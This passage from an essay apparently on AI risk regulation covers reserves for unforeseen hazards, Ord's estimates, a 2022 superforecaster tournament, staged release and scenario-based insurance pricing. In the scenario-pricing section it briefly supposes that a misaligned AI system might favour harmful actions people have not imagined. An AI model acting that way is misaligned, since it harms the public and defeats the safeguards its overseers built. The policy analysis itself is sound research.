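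Ord gives a separate figure of 1 in 50 for "other" human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology, permanent dystopias and microbes brought back from other planets. Those hazards are already identified, so they would belong among the allocations. *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that the unforeseen and "other" categories make up most of Ord's total risk outside AI and engineered pandemics.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century is about 1 in 3,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. If AI were responsible for a third of that, unforeseen AI hazards alone would exceed the target of 1 in 10,000 a year. The target also covers much smaller catastrophes than Ord had in mind, which would add to the excess.

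Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly narrow and argues that people may remain unsure of the order of magnitude after years of research. Smaller disasters offer a partial check. If unforeseen existential catastrophes are as likely as 1 in 30, somewhat smaller unforeseen disasters should be more frequent, yet no unforeseen human-caused disaster has killed a tenth of humanity. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because the danger may come from technologies that are new or don't exist yet.

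A forecasting tournament provides a less direct estimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, about threats to humanity up to 2100. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The organisers asked for the total separately from the individual causes, so the difference between the total and the sum of the listed causes might show how much risk the forecasters attributed to unlisted ones. The table uses the superforecasters' medians from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

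| Cause | Over 10% of people die within five years | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of listed causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |
| Gap as a share of the total | 12% | 53% |

The gap of 53% may contain no allowance for unknown hazards, because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. If three forecasters each see a 1% risk from a different cause and no risk from any other, the median for every cause is zero and the median total is 1%, although nobody has left any room for unlisted causes. The figures for pathogens also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which some participants did not answer. If the gap were a true reserve for unlisted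 causes, the multipliers would be about 1.1 for catastrophe and 2.1 for extinction, but they would apply to threats to humanity in general, not to threats from AI.

The forecasts are hard to assess. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or less, and participants last changed their answers in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument, with rewards for persuasion, did little to change either group's views or settle their disagreement. A regulator who convened a panel to choose a reserve could expect similar problems.

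### The case against a number

A good estimate of the risk from unknown hazards needs a population of similar cases, and no such population exists for AI. Benjamin and colleagues could calculate multipliers for rockets because rockets had failed many times. A regulator who applies a multiplier of 10 to AI is assuming that language models resemble early Soviet rockets in the relevant way, and nobody has tested this.

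It would also take a very long time to correct a wrong figure from experience. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a century without one would be 99%. If the risk were ten times as high, the chance would still be 90%. A regulator might therefore keep far too small a reserve for generations.

False precision is another problem. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed to a public survey in its report, in which asking people for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered their estimates by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably influenced the tournament's participants less. Even a much smaller effect would matter for a reserve. If changing the form of the question lowered the estimate of a missing risk by a factor of 100, an estimate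 equal to the whole target would fall to 1% of it.

Finally, people can come to treat a reserve as permission to add risk. When a table lists 90% of a target as unassigned, developers with a promising new model will ask for some of it. The cheese factory took the lake's margin this way, and the NRC could relax its plant goals for similar reasons. A developer that stays within its own allocation may also see no reason to reduce its risk further.

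The first two objections apply to a reserve of zero as much as to one of 90%. No population of past cases supports zero, a century without a catastrophe would not confirm it, and no figure is more precise. The objections do refute the claim that 90% is a measurement. They are weaker against a default that the regulator openly chooses and that developers can lower with evidence, just as regulators can raise drinking water's share of a safe dose when they have data. The worry about permission applies more to a written reserve, and a better number would not remove it. To address it, the regulator would need a rule about who may draw on the reserve and what they have to show.

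### Rules that need no probability

Some safety rules don't require an estimate of the risk from unknown hazards. Aviation, for example, has a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. A similar rule for AI could require that preventing a disaster never depend on a single filter, employee or server setting. Such a rule can protect against causes nobody has listed, but it can't be used to determine how much total risk society is accepting, and it fails if an unforeseen hazard gets past every safeguard at once.

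Ziosi and colleagues describe several other rules from established industries, including one that requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This rule helps with the permission problem, because a developer below its limit must still take any precaution that is cheap for the protection it gives. But the developer has to judge how much protection a precaution gives, which is hardest for dangers it hasn't thought of.

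European transport regulators instead compare a new system with the best existing practice and require that it add no more risk. A railway has a stable record to compare with, but AI developers choose different baselines, including their own last model and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can rise unnoticed as these baselines move. If a regulator tolerated each model being 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor would be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

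When probabilities are too uncertain to use, climate and disaster planners sometimes test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most. An AI regulator could compare immediate release, limited release and delay this way. One future could be a fast-spreading failure of unknown cause, which the regulator could include without describing its mechanism. This method can replace a number when the task is to choose between options. But someone must still decide which futures to include and how bad an outcome is acceptable, and the method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

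### Staged release with monitoring

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and expand access in steps while watching what happens. In the flawed-argument formula, this lowers the term for the risk given an incomplete hazard list, because an unforeseen hazard usually does less harm among 1,000 users than among 100 million. What the developer observes at each step can also replace some of the guesswork.

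Suppose an unlisted failure occurs on average once in every million days of use. A trial with 1,000 users for 100 days has about a 10% chance of revealing it. If the model is then released to 100 million daily users, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. The developer will soon notice and can withdraw the model if each failure is minor, but if a single failure can be catastrophic, a trial without failures is poor evidence that the release is safe.

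Staged release also helps little when a step can't be reversed. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and switching off a model doesn't undo its discovery of a flaw in cryptography. Some hazards may appear only when many systems interact, which a small trial wouldn't reproduce. The developer must decide when the evidence is good enough for the next stage, and that decision depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring can justify shrinking a reserve over time, but it can't determine the reserve's initial size.

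### Pricing imagined disasters

One scenario in the US Treasury's terrorism exercise is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Before the plan to copy that exercise, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious process, in which one team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. An agency would add the results to its total estimate, publish them and commission another story.

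The proposal divides all possible catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined ones. The expected yearly loss from an imagined catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. For example, a scenario that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would cost $50 billion has an expected loss of $50 million a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate in this organised way might have, say, a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario, so that analyst's total would be $40 million a year too low on average.

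Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is meant to prevent exaggeration as well as complacency. The underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability because they had no part in writing it. But they have no real event to compare their figures with. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, though Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. They add that a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that people have not imagined, so some stories may have to stay secret.

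This method can replace part of the reserve, because each new scenario moves some risk from the unknown part of the budget to a named allocation with its own estimate. Catastrophes nobody has imagined still have no estimate, and Carpenter and colleagues treat them as outside the model. They also warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk.

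An agency could roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two teams list scenarios separately and comparing the lists, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. If one team listed 40 scenarios, the other listed 30, and 12 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The teams would have found 58 of them, leaving 42. The real number would probably be higher, because a scenario that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other. The estimate also doesn't show how likely or harmful the missing scenarios are, so the agency would still have to use its judgment to decide what share of the target to reserve for them.
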